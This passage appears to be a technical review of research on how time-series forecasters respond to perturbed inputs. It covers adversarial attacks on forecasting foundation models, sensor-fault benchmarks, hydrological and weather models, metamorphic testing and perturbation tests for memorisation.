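Longer input windows improved clean accuracy but made PGD more damaging. When Zhang and colleagues extended the window from 128 to 512 readings and let the attack alter half of it, the forecast error rose more than sevenfold. The models may have become more sensitive to each reading, or the error may have risen because the attack could alter 256 readings instead of 64. Repeating the test with 64 altered readings in both windows would help separate these explanations.

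Across four model families with two or three sizes each, larger models were mostly more vulnerable to PGD when $\epsilon$ was 0.5 and the attack could change every reading. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's weak accuracy on unperturbed data. Under SimBA, they found no consistent effect of size.

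A window of 128 readings has 128 independent directions whatever the size of the model, which counts against the suggestion that extra capacity creates more directions for an attack to exploit. Larger models could still respond more steeply along some of those directions, and the input Jacobian would show this directly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the most vulnerable readings by calculating the gradient of the attack's objective for each time step and recording the 25 largest values. Readings close to the forecast period appeared most often. We'd expect this from a good forecaster of many series, because recent readings usually carry the most information about the next value, so it is not evidence of overfitting. For example, a forecaster that repeats the last reading is sensitive only to that reading.

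Moirai's pattern is more suspicious. The model was sensitive at particular positions in the window across different data sets, possibly because it processes the input in fixed blocks, or patches. As the window slides forward, a given hour of demand changes position, so its importance shouldn't depend on where the block boundaries fall. Such sensitivity would be a flaw in the model's design, which could arise without any accidental pattern in the training series.

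### Forecasters that use language models

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three kinds of forecaster. LLMTime writes the series as text and asks a general language model to continue it. TimeLLM converts the series into a form that a language model can process, and they fine-tuned it on 10% of each data set. TimeGPT was trained from the start on time series rather than text. For comparison, they tested two ordinary neural forecasters, iTransformer and TimesNet, trained on the full training data.

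Each forecaster read 96 values and predicted 48. The perturbation budget was 2% of the data set's mean. For the demand series in the earlier example, that would be 600 megawatts, or 0.12 standard deviations, well below the budgets in the foundation-model study. As a control, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of the same strength.

In one comparison on five data sets, researchers concluded that the attack does much more damage than noise. On ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the mean squared errors are less clear evidence of this.

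| Forecaster | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| TimeLLM | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| TimeGPT | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| iTransformer | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.075 |

The attack raised the error by about 17% with GPT-4, compared with 7% for noise. But it barely affected TimeGPT, and noise raised TimeLLM's error more than the attack did. Noise slightly improved the Mistral forecasts, which suggests that differences of about 0.003 may be due to chance. The comparison with ordinary forecasters is also mixed, since the attack raised iTransformer's error by 6% and TimeGPT's by only 2%.

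The attack, as the paper describes it, is weak. It adds a small random signal to the window, measures the change in the loss, and divides this change by the signal at each reading to estimate a gradient. It then keeps only the gradient's signs. Because the change in the loss is a single number, these signs either all match those of the random signal or are all reversed. Even the more damaging of these two patterns usually does much less damage than the worst pattern in the budget, so TimeGPT's small response is weak evidence that it is stable.

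*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasters that carry a running summary of the past from step to step. It reports that its model-free, black-box attacks caused at least 33% more mean absolute error than PGD with a small step size. Part of that gap may be due to the small steps, which can keep PGD from using its full perturbation budget. The paper also reports that a form of adversarial training reduced error under attack by up to 10%.

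### Attacks on energy forecasts

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, used the attack from the language-model study on two electricity forecasters, TimesFM-2.5 and a version of TimeLLM. They also used GenIAS, which generates realistic anomalies instead of searching for the most damaging change. The paper is mainly about a system that detects and repairs altered inputs, but it also reports how far the forecasts moved without that system.

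The measure is the relative squared error, which divides the squared change by the variation of the unaltered series around its mean. For forecasts, it compares the attacked forecast with the clean one, not with actual demand, so a large value doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

| Data | Attack | Change in input | Change in TimesFM forecast | Change in TimeLLM forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
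| Twelve PJM regions or companies | Gradient estimate | 2.42 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Twelve PJM regions or companies | GenIAS | 11.54 | 1.28 | 10.42 |
| Romania | Gradient estimate | 2.52 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Romania | GenIAS | 9.52 | 1.11 | 5.42 |
| Individual customers | Gradient estimate | 519,363 | 3,627 | 25 |
| Individual customers | GenIAS | 144 | 452,258 | 196 |

The table is poor evidence of brittleness because the values in its input column are so large. A value of 2.42 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.6 standard deviations per reading, and 11.54 to about 3.4. A limit of 0.12 standard deviations would give a value of only 0.014. Either these attacks were much larger than those in the language-model study, or some nearly flat windows inflated the measure.

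The enormous values in the last two rows probably come from near-flat windows. When a customer uses almost no electricity for ten days, their usage barely varies, so dividing by that variation can turn a modest change into a huge number. Medians would have made these rows easier to interpret. TimesFM's forecasts moved less than TimeLLM's on the regional data and far more on the customer data, and we can't say which result is typical.

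### Sensor faults and regime changes

Most input errors in practice come from faulty equipment or missing data, and they tend to have a recognisable shape. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters on four simulated faults of this kind: brief spikes that also arrive at the wrong time, groups of series that stop moving together, regime changes that alter the trend and seasonality while some readings are hidden, and sensor failures that spread to other series. They placed each fault, at five levels of severity, in a part of the window likely to matter for the forecast, and compared the forecasts with and without the fault against the same outcome.

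Fourteen of the models were trained on each data set for at most ten epochs. Four statistical forecasters worked from each window separately, and three foundation models received no further training. Spikes and broken relationships raised a model's error by at most 18% in the median case. Regime changes and spreading failures caused all 884 cases in which error grew at least tenfold. The table gives mean squared errors for some of the models.

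| Model | Clean | With faults | Average ratio across data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 1.24 | 129.5 | 106 |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 | 55 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153.1 | 366 |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 165.6 | 512 |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 555 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are accurate but fragile. However, a forecaster that repeats the last reading (first row of the table) can't be overfitted, and its error still rose about a hundredfold under the faults. The three foundation models' errors under the faults were only 18% to 28% higher than that forecaster's. Much of their apparent fragility could come from following the most recent readings, which the faults had moved far. If the series were standardised, as the clean errors suggest, the two damaging faults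 moved the last reading by roughly 16 standard deviations.

The paper's main result is a correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness across the 21 models. But it ranks robustness by the relative rise in error, which penalizes accurate models. If every model had the same error under a fault, the most accurate one would rank last and the correlation would be −1. Ranking the models by their mean error under faults instead gives a correlation of about 0.05. Clean accuracy still doesn't predict performance under these faults, but choosing the most accurate model doesn't systematically mean choosing the most fragile one. N-BEATS had the lowest clean error and the fourth-lowest error under faults.

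The regime-change test may also score forecasts against the wrong outcome. It adds a new trend to the recent history but keeps the original future as the outcome. If demand has been rising and the altered history shows it falling for the last two days, a model that continues the fall gets a larger error than one that ignores it. This is fair if the fall is a sensor fault, but the paper's motivating example is a grid entering emergency operation, and in an emergency the future would normally change too.

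This may partly explain why the LSTM and the GRU did so well. Both are recurrent networks whose internal values stay between −1 and 1, so an ordinary linear output layer can produce only a limited range of forecasts, however extreme the input. This limit helps when a sensor fails badly, but it would make forecasts worse if demand truly moved outside its usual range.

### Rating models on stock prices

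In *Creating a Causally Grounded Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness of AI*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested eleven forecasting models and three baselines on a year of share prices from six companies. They set some prices to zero, halved them or deleted them. For models that also take charts as input, they changed the colours or blackened a single pixel. They also supplied a separate system's estimates of market sentiment, which may be wrong.

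Their method is meant to separate the effect of a perturbation from the effect of the company or industry. Suppose missing prices are more common for volatile companies, whose prices are also harder to forecast. Comparing windows with and without missing prices would then make the missing values look more harmful than they are. The method adjusts for this by matching similar cases, then measures the average perturbation effect, which is how much a perturbation changes the expected value of the largest error in a forecast.

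This adjustment is useful for naturally occurring faults. When testers create the faults themselves, they can avoid the problem by forecasting every window twice, with and without the perturbation, so that the company and time period are the same in both forecasts. Zhao and colleagues used this paired design.

Another part of the rating measures whether errors differ between groups, such as industries. It compares each pair of groups with a t-test and adds 1 point if the difference is significant at 95% confidence, another 0.8 at 75% and another 0.6 at 60%. Two groups with no real difference would still score 0.49 points on average, because the difference would be significant by chance 5%, 25% and 40% of the time. Overlapping windows would raise this average further, since the t-test assumes independent errors.

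Lakkaraju and colleagues found that models designed for time series, and models that combine numbers with images, were more robust and accurate than general-purpose ones. This is compatible with the poor results for foundation models in *TS-Fault* because the two studies used different comparison groups. A model can respond less to a missing price than a general chatbot and still respond more than a small network trained on the series. The Lakkaraju study also covered only six companies over one year, which is a narrow basis for a general rating.

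### Whether the same models withstand faults and attacks

None of these comparisons includes both sensor faults and attacks on the same models and windows, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether a model that copes with faults also copes with attacks. Knowing this would be useful because faults are easier to simulate and don't require gradients.

TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai appear in both the foundation-model study and *TS-Fault*, and TimesFM has the highest relative rise in error in both. But under SimBA its average deviation was about five times that of Chronos or Moirai, while under faults the three models' mean errors were within 8% of each other. The two studies may also have used different model versions and data sets, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

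The language-model study has more overlap because it applied noise and an attack to the same forecasters. On ETTh1, the models that noise affected more were generally also affected more by the attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 across the seven models in the table. This agreement is unsurprising because the attack is close to a random pattern, and we can't tell from it whether resistance to noise would predict resistance to PGD.

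Fault tests and adversarial attacks may agree only partly, because a drifting sensor resembles the constant shift that failed to separate the three-weight forecasters. A fault test with only slow drift could therefore miss differences that an attack would reveal.

### Running the same tests on training data

Some of these studies could be extended to look for overfitting with little extra work. Zhao and colleagues trained fourteen of their models themselves and released them with the code that generates the faults, so someone could apply the same faults to windows from the training period and compare all four errors. The two ordinary forecasters in the language-model study would allow the same comparison. TimeLLM would be especially interesting to test this way, because it was trained on only 10% of each data set and noise raised its error by 15%, the largest increase in the table.

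The comparison is much harder for foundation models. Their pretraining data are large and only partly open to inspection, and Zhao and colleagues note that these data often overlap with the public collections that supply test sets. A tester may therefore believe a series is held out when it was in the pretraining data. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that with such varied training data, it isn't obvious what would count as a shift away from the training distribution.

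Readings recorded after a model's release are one safe source of held-out data. The tester also needs series that were certainly in the pretraining data to compare them with, and these should have similar noise and seasonality. Otherwise, a difference in error under attack could come from the series themselves. The rating method of Lakkaraju and colleagues is designed to work without access to training data, which makes it easy to apply to commercial models but rules out this comparison.

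## How much a forecast should change when its input changes

Suppose the latest demand reading is 500 megawatts higher than a grid operator expected. If someone has falsified the reading, actual demand is the same as before and the forecast should barely change. If a steelworks has just started up, demand really is higher, and a forecast that doesn't change will be wrong. The model receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can't respond correctly to both.

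Adversarial tests mostly compare the altered forecast with the original outcome, which is right only for a falsified reading.

### The best response to a doubtful reading

A forecaster that can't tell the two cases apart does best by responding partially. Suppose real demand differs from expectations with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, and meter errors have a standard deviation of 150. If both are normally distributed and independent, the share of a surprise that the forecaster should treat as real is

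$$K = \frac{300^2}{300^2 + 150^2} = 0.8$$

It should therefore treat 400 of the 500 megawatts as real and, if changes in demand usually last, raise its forecast by 400. With a worse meter, whose errors had a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, it should raise its forecast by 250.

An attacker who falsifies the reading by 500 megawatts still moves this ideal forecast by 400. A model that moved less under attack would be less accurate on ordinary days, unless it had other information, such as a second meter.

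A tester can score the response by comparing the change in each forecast, $\Delta\hat{x}_n$, with the change that should have occurred, $\Delta x^*_n$:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\Delta\hat{x}_n - \Delta x^*_n|$$

An invariance test sets every $\Delta x^*_n$ to zero. A constant forecast then gets a perfect score of 0, although it is useless. If half the test cases contained real input changes that should move the forecast by 400 megawatts, the constant forecast would score 200.

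Finding $\Delta x^*_n$ is hard because historical data contain what happened after the actual input but not what would have happened after a different one.

### River flow in 1,347 German catchments

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* compares two models that forecast daily river flow from precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if enough were available). One is HBV, a conceptual model that tracks water through five stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and has 14 parameters for each catchment. The other is a single LSTM trained on all the catchments, with 16 learned numbers to describe each one.

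The researchers measured accuracy with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which is 1 for a perfect forecast:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the ratio of their means. A forecast with a correlation of 0.9, a standard deviation 10% too low and a mean flow 10% too high has a KGE of 0.83. A forecast of zero flow every day has a KGE of −0.73 if we count its undefined correlation as zero, and no attack can lower it.

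The attack was single-step FGSM with a budget of 0.2, so it could change daily precipitation by 0.2 millimetres and temperature by 0.2°C. The median KGE fell from 0.833 to 0.728 for the LSTM and from 0.681 to 0.517 for HBV. The LSTM under attack was still typically more accurate than HBV without an attack. The attack was designed to raise the mean squared error and did so in every catchment, while KGE improved in only five catchments for the LSTM and three for HBV.

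The researchers chose a budget smaller than typical errors in the weather data, which are 1 to 2 millimetres a day for precipitation. But daily errors partly cancel over a year, whereas an attack can push the data in one direction for months. An extra 0.2 millimetres every day adds up to 73 millimetres a year. In a representative catchment, two precipitation data sets differed by 1.38 millimetres on an average day, but by only 0.09 millimetres a day in their long-term averages. An attack could therefore be smaller than the typical error on any single day and still exceed the usual long-term error.

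#### Comparing the models at equal skill

Because the LSTM started out more accurate, the researchers also grouped the results by pre-attack KGE. The table gives the median fall in KGE and the median rise in mean squared error.

| KGE before attack | HBV, fall in KGE | LSTM, fall in KGE | HBV, rise in squared error | LSTM, rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
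| 0.7–0.8 | 0.130 | 0.102 | 0.145 | 0.074 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.105 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.188 | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.066 |
| 0–0.5 | 0.220 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.038 |

HBV lost more in every group on both measures, so its lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because each row can contain different catchments for the two models. A river on which HBV reaches 0.85 is probably easy to predict, and the LSTM may score even higher there.

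Overfitting is unlikely to explain HBV's greater sensitivity. HBV has 14 parameters per catchment, or about 19,000 in total, while the LSTM has roughly 300,000 weights and catchment descriptors. HBV also has to account for all the water it receives, so extra rain must be stored, return to the air or flow into the river. This could make it respond more strongly even if it hasn't fitted any noise. The study doesn't report errors on adversarially perturbed inputs from the training period, which would be needed to check either model for overfitting.

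#### Near-linear responses

When the researchers increased the budget from 0 to 0.5, the predicted flow changed almost in proportion to it. They fitted a straight line to each day's predictions in one catchment, and the median $R^2$ was 0.995 for the LSTM and 0.993 for HBV. The median slopes were 0.160 and 0.265, so on a typical day a budget of 0.2 moved the LSTM's forecast by about 0.03 millimetres and HBV's by about 0.05.

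The LSTM's output passes through two small layers of units that are linear on either side of a threshold, and fewer than about 3% of these units crossed it. HBV also consists largely of linear steps and thresholds, so a small change usually leaves it on the same side of each threshold. Almost any smooth model looks linear over a short enough distance, so this finding applies to small perturbations and doesn't extend to floods or droughts.

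The researchers then replaced the attack with 100 random patterns in the same catchment. The responses were still close to linear, so this behaviour was not specific to the FGSM direction. The typical slope was also similar from one random pattern to another.

They also argue that a stronger attack couldn't do much more damage to such a nearly linear model. This doesn't quite follow, because one day's rain affects the flow on many later days, and usually no single perturbation is worst for all of them. An iterative attack could find a perturbation that does more damage overall. The researchers tried one on several catchments and report nearly the same damage. This is better evidence than the argument from linearity, though they don't give the figures.

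#### What the right response would be

We can't infer from either model's response how the river would respond. In a very dry catchment, a little extra rain may produce no flow until the soil reaches some threshold, after which flow jumps, whereas in a saturated catchment nearly all the extra rain runs off. The researchers say they don't know how a real catchment would respond to their perturbations, so they can't tell whether the models' current robustness is a strength or a defect.

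Squared error rose more in drier catchments, with rank correlations of 0.76 for HBV and 0.69 for the LSTM. This may be partly because the budget was fixed at 0.2 millimetres, which is a larger share of the rain in a dry place. But real dry catchments might also respond sharply, in which case a model that smoothed out the response would score higher on robustness despite describing the river less accurately.

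### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the correct forecast may still know how it should change when the input changes. In metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, the tester states a relation between two outputs, runs the program on an original and an altered input, and checks whether the relation holds.

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) describe an early application to forecasting in *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*. They tested a program that predicts computer outages from measurements such as memory use. One relation was that if a constant $k$ is added to all the training and validation data and the LSTM is retrained, the training error should stay about the same and the forecast should rise by $k$. Before training, the program rescales every value by subtracting the smallest value in the data and dividing by the range. Adding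 $k$ raises every value, including the smallest, by the same amount and leaves the range unchanged, so the network is trained on the same numbers as before. The program adds $k$ back when it converts the forecast to the original units. If the forecast doesn't rise by $k$, there is probably a bug in the code.

Another relation requires the forecast to change. The tester adds a large constant to the validation data but not the training data, then subtracts it from the resulting forecast. The result should differ clearly from the original forecast. If the two are exactly the same, the program has probably calculated the minimum and maximum from the validation data, which it shouldn't use for this purpose. But identical forecasts are correct if the program is meant to rescale each window by its own values, so the tester has to know the intended behavior.

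Dwarakanath and colleagues wrote 19 relations and found eight previously unknown problems in a program that had already passed the usual accuracy checks. They also inserted 44 bugs into a similar forecaster, and the relations detected 29 of them.

Random variation in training makes these checks harder to interpret. Ten ordinary training runs on identical data gave forecasts from 33 to 83 for the same input, with a mean of 72.5. Dwarakanath and colleagues propose reporting a bug when a retrained model's forecast falls outside 63.4 to 81.6. But that range is a 95% confidence interval for the mean of ten runs, and two of the ten ordinary runs fall outside it. A range for single runs would be about 44 to 101, which is too wide to catch small bugs. Comparing averages of several runs would be more reliable.

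#### Relations for a trained forecaster

These relations mainly check the code around the network. The tester can study what a trained model has learned by altering its input without retraining it. Here are some possible relations for electricity demand.

| Change to the input | Expected change in the forecast | Does a constant forecast pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A new factory permanently adds 100 megawatts to every reading | Up by 100 megawatts | No |
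| An unrelated series changes | None | Yes |
| A hot afternoon is forecast to be 2°C hotter | No decrease | Yes |

The constant forecast passes the last check because the relation specifies only the direction of the change. A tester can exclude it by requiring a minimum increase, but has to justify the minimum chosen.

Adding a constant is a particularly easy check for a linear forecaster to pass, because its weights only need to sum to 1. Every model in the three-weight example therefore passes, including the overfitted one.

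Failing the check doesn't prove that a model is faulty either. Suppose demand tends to return to an average of 30,000 megawatts, closing 10% of the gap every hour. A good forecaster then raises its next-hour forecast by only 90 megawatts when every reading rises by 100. That is right if the extra demand fades as usual, but too low if the demand comes from a new factory that will keep running.

Relations based on physical limits are often easier to defend. A hydrologist could add rain to a river model's input and check that the total extra flow never exceeds the extra rain. The hydrological study recommends such tests for future work, partly because earlier research had found machine-learning models that predicted smaller floods after more rain.

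### Weather models and the butterfly effect

Weather forecasting has a much better reference for how much a forecast should change. Physicists know the main equations of the atmosphere, and conventional weather models solve them approximately. These simulations show the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow very quickly in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales, until even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

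In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather, with ICON, a conventional weather model. They ran five forecasts with each model, starting from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere in one experiment and a thousand times smaller in another.

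They measured how far the forecasts spread apart with the difference kinetic energy, the variance of the two horizontal wind components across the forecasts:

$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

With full-size differences, the two models behaved similarly. After three days, ICON's spread was 1.9 times Pangu's, mostly because Pangu's shrank on the first day. With the tiny differences, ICON's spread rose sharply within hours, while Pangu's grew only about threefold in three days and ended about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Spread here is a variance, so Pangu's typical wind differences were about 300 times too small.

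Making the starting differences a thousand times smaller made Pangu's later differences almost a thousand times smaller too. The river models also responded proportionally, which was a convenient simplification for them. A proportional response is wrong for the atmosphere because it implies that more accurate measurements can extend forecasts without limit. At ICON's growth rate for large errors, 1.7 per day, each tenfold cut in the starting error would extend the forecast by $\ln(100)/1.7 \approx 2.7$ days. In the conventional simulations, the gain shrinks as the starting error falls.

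#### Larger changes

Pangu responds more realistically to large, deliberate changes. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classical experiments that didn't resemble Pangu's training data. They added local disturbances to a steady average atmosphere and tracked the speed and form of the resulting signals. They also added a constant source of heat in the tropics, and the model produced the circulation that theory predicts near such a source, along with large waves spreading towards the poles.

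In these cases the world has changed, so the forecast should change too. Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu encodes realistic physics. Their result is also some evidence against overfitting, because a model that had learned only chance patterns in past weather would be unlikely to respond correctly to an artificial heat source. The result doesn't conflict with the missing butterfly effect, because the two studies changed the input by very different amounts.

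#### Six AI models and a false pass

In a larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models with the same tiny perturbations, looking for six signs of the butterfly effect. These included fast early growth, growth at small scales and in areas of rain, and a limit to predictability that better measurements can't remove. In ICON, this limit was 12 to 13 days by their definition. No AI model showed all six signs consistently.

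Rounding errors on graphics processors made GraphCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM seem to pass part of the test. The errors were larger than the perturbations, so the test was measuring numerical noise. On these processors, all three models showed faster early growth, and GraphCast even indicated a predictability limit of about 15 days. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five.

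The same problem could affect any test with a very small perturbation budget. Running the model twice on identical input will reveal noise that varies between runs, but it will miss any rounding errors that repeat exactly, so the tester should also repeat part of the test at higher numerical precision.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four AI models that produce a range of forecasts from one starting state. At large scales, the spread of these forecasts grew much as it did in the leading European conventional system. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. But at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the conventional system's spread was already at its maximum at the start, and three of the four AI models started with as much spread, so there was no growth left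 to observe. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started well below that level and did not rise, and 400 kilometres is close to the finest detail it can represent.

### Why a weaker response can be more accurate

Selz and Craig trace the weak response to the training data. The reconstructed weather used for training differs from the true weather by about the full present uncertainty, which is a thousand times larger than their perturbations. A network trained to minimise squared error on such data learns to predict the average outcome over all the true states its input might represent. Changing the input by a thousandth of its usual error barely moves that average. The weak response is therefore correct for the model's task, for the same reason that the ideal demand forecaster gave its meter reading less than full weight.

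In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different explanation, which is that coarse-graining removes small, fast processes from the training data. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on all the variables at every simulation step, small errors grew rapidly, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

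All these networks minimised squared error, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that averaging over outcomes isn't the main cause. That doesn't fully follow, because a network given every variable has only one possible next state and nothing to average, while averaging can still matter for a network given only the slow variables, since many fast states are possible. Their better evidence is that diffusion models, which generate individual outcomes instead of an average, also lacked the butterfly effect.

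Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which exists in four versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version runs 24 times as often, so its own errors have more chances to build up. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and its early error growth didn't always occur where it was raining. They therefore call its behaviour "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

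They also trained networks to predict the past. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards should make small errors grow very rapidly, yet one network's predictions were skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This is another sign that the networks have learned a smoother system than the real one.

### When too little sensitivity does harm

A weak response to tiny errors doesn't seem to make everyday weather forecasts worse. Selz and Craig point out that present measurement errors are large and most AI models handle the growth of large errors realistically. They estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if initial errors fell to about 10% of their current size. It may already matter in unusual situations, however, such as heavy storms over North America.

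The fault matters more when someone uses the model to answer a different question. A weather service deciding whether to pay for better measurements would overestimate how much further ahead those measurements would let it forecast. A service that ran several forecasts from slightly different starting states would get nearly identical results and could mistake their agreement for certainty.

In river forecasting, the danger is that a forecast changes too little. An LSTM's limited output range helps when a sensor fails but is a hazard in a flood. According to the hydrological study, an LSTM's maximum prediction is often below the highest flow in its own training data, so the model can stop responding just when a flood warning depends on it. An attack that changes rainfall by 0.2 millimetres a day won't reveal this, and near the maximum the model will look exceptionally stable.

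Finding this fault requires a large, realistic change to the input. A tester could add 60 millimetres of rain over three days to a catchment that is already saturated, where most of the extra water should reach the river. If the predicted flow rises by only 5 millimetres in total, the model is responding too little. The cause could be a built-in limit or a lack of large floods in the training data, rather than overfitting. Overfitting is more likely if the model responded fully to similar floods in its training period but not to held-out ones.

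## Using perturbations to detect memorisation

A river model that has memorised a storm from its training data can predict the flood that followed without having learned how rain becomes flow. On the original input, its forecast may match that of a model that has learned this. According to the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, a small change to the input should make performance on memorised material collapse, because the input no longer matches what the model stored. Performance based on learned structure should decline gradually.

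The evidence comes mainly from language models. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, illustrate the hypothesis with GPT-4o. As they altered more of the prompt, the model's completions of a Shakespeare poem deteriorated abruptly, while its completions of a BBC text too recent to be in its training data deteriorated gradually.

### Eight code models

Djiré and colleagues then tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. When a task began with a written description, they paraphrased it, and when a task began with code, they gave more and more of the variables random names. Neither change should alter the right answer. They used five levels of change, sampled three answers at each level, and scored each problem by the largest drop in performance between neighbouring levels:

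$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

Here $m_j$ is the average performance at level $j$. If a model's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in five equal steps, its sensitivity is 0.14. If most of the fall happens in one step, from 0.9 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.6.

| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.2–0.4 |
| Writing code, StarCoder on the APPS benchmark | about 0.8 |
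| Writing tests for code | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing programs, Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing programs, other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding security flaws, CVEFixes | below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws, other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |
| Summarising code | below 0.3 |

StarCoder's result on APPS supports the hypothesis, because the paper lists APPS among the model's training data. But the training data also includes CodeContest, another of the code-writing benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out there in the same way.

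Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge. Sensitivity does seem to rise with task difficulty, since every model was more sensitive when writing tests than when writing code.

Low sensitivity is also ambiguous. Researchers have often suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes leaked into training data, yet both had low sensitivity scores. The models may have learned general patterns from them. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that training on many near-copies of an example could teach a model to tolerate small changes to it, so that performance collapses only after larger ones. Sensitivity can also be low because the model already fails on the original problem, so its performance can't fall further.

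The measure also tends to overstate sensitivity, because it takes the largest of several noisy differences. If each answer either passes or fails, and a model solves a problem half the time at random, its expected score is about 0.5 even when the changes have no effect. The researchers averaged three repetitions of the whole procedure, which doesn't remove this bias, but their low sampling temperature should reduce it by making the answers less random.

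*Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (2025) describes a similar contrast in text. When the opening of a passage changed, the Pythia language models lost much more accuracy on memorised passages than on others. This is partly because a memorised passage is, by definition, one that the model completes correctly from the exact opening, so its score starts high and has further to fall.

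### Why a forecaster may not collapse

Results from code and text do not establish the same pattern for time series. Renaming a variable in code leaves the right answer unchanged, but raising a demand reading may change the correct forecast. A forecaster that has fitted noise may also get steadily worse under perturbation instead of collapsing. For example, the worst error of the overfitted three-weight forecaster rises linearly with the perturbation budget.

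A forecaster can memorise all its training data and still not respond to a perturbation. Suppose it stores every training window and repeats whatever followed the stored window most similar to its input. Its training error is zero. If the original window is still the closest match after a perturbation, the forecast doesn't change, so the forecaster looks perfectly stable on its training data. Overlapping training windows might have a similar effect in a neural network, like the near-copies of code.

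### Perturbed trajectories of chaotic systems

Simulated systems remove one of these difficulties, because a tester can compute the right forecast for any altered input. Kanwal and Tran used chaotic systems, in which small differences can grow rapidly, in their 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Memorization and Generalization in Forecasting Models via Structured Perturbations*. They perturbed training trajectories to make two test sets. The new trajectories diverge from the originals as little as possible over a fixed time in one set, and as much as possible in the other.

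Suppose each step of a system doubles differences in one direction and halves them in another. After eight steps, a shift of 0.001 in the doubling direction has grown to 0.256, while the same shift in the halving direction has shrunk to 0.000004. More generally, a small initial shift $\delta(0)$ becomes

$$\delta(T) \approx M\,\delta(0)$$

after time $T$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the trajectory. One way to build the two test sets is to compute the directions that $M$ stretches most and least.

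In the example, a forecaster that replays the training trajectory would have almost no error on the slowly diverging set and an error of 0.256 on the fast-diverging one. A forecaster that had learned the system's equations would do well on both.

Kanwal and Tran report a consistent trade-off across neural architectures between accuracy on the training data and accuracy outside the training distribution. Their abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the architectures or systems, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. The trade-off may also be specific to small data sets, for which they propose the method. A fast-diverging trajectory soon reaches states unlike any in a small training set, but in a larger set it may pass close to another training trajectory, and a forecaster could do well by replaying that one instead.

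Fast-diverging trajectories may also simply be harder to forecast. A tester can check this by applying the same two perturbations to trajectories outside the training set, where memorisation can't cause a gap between their effects.

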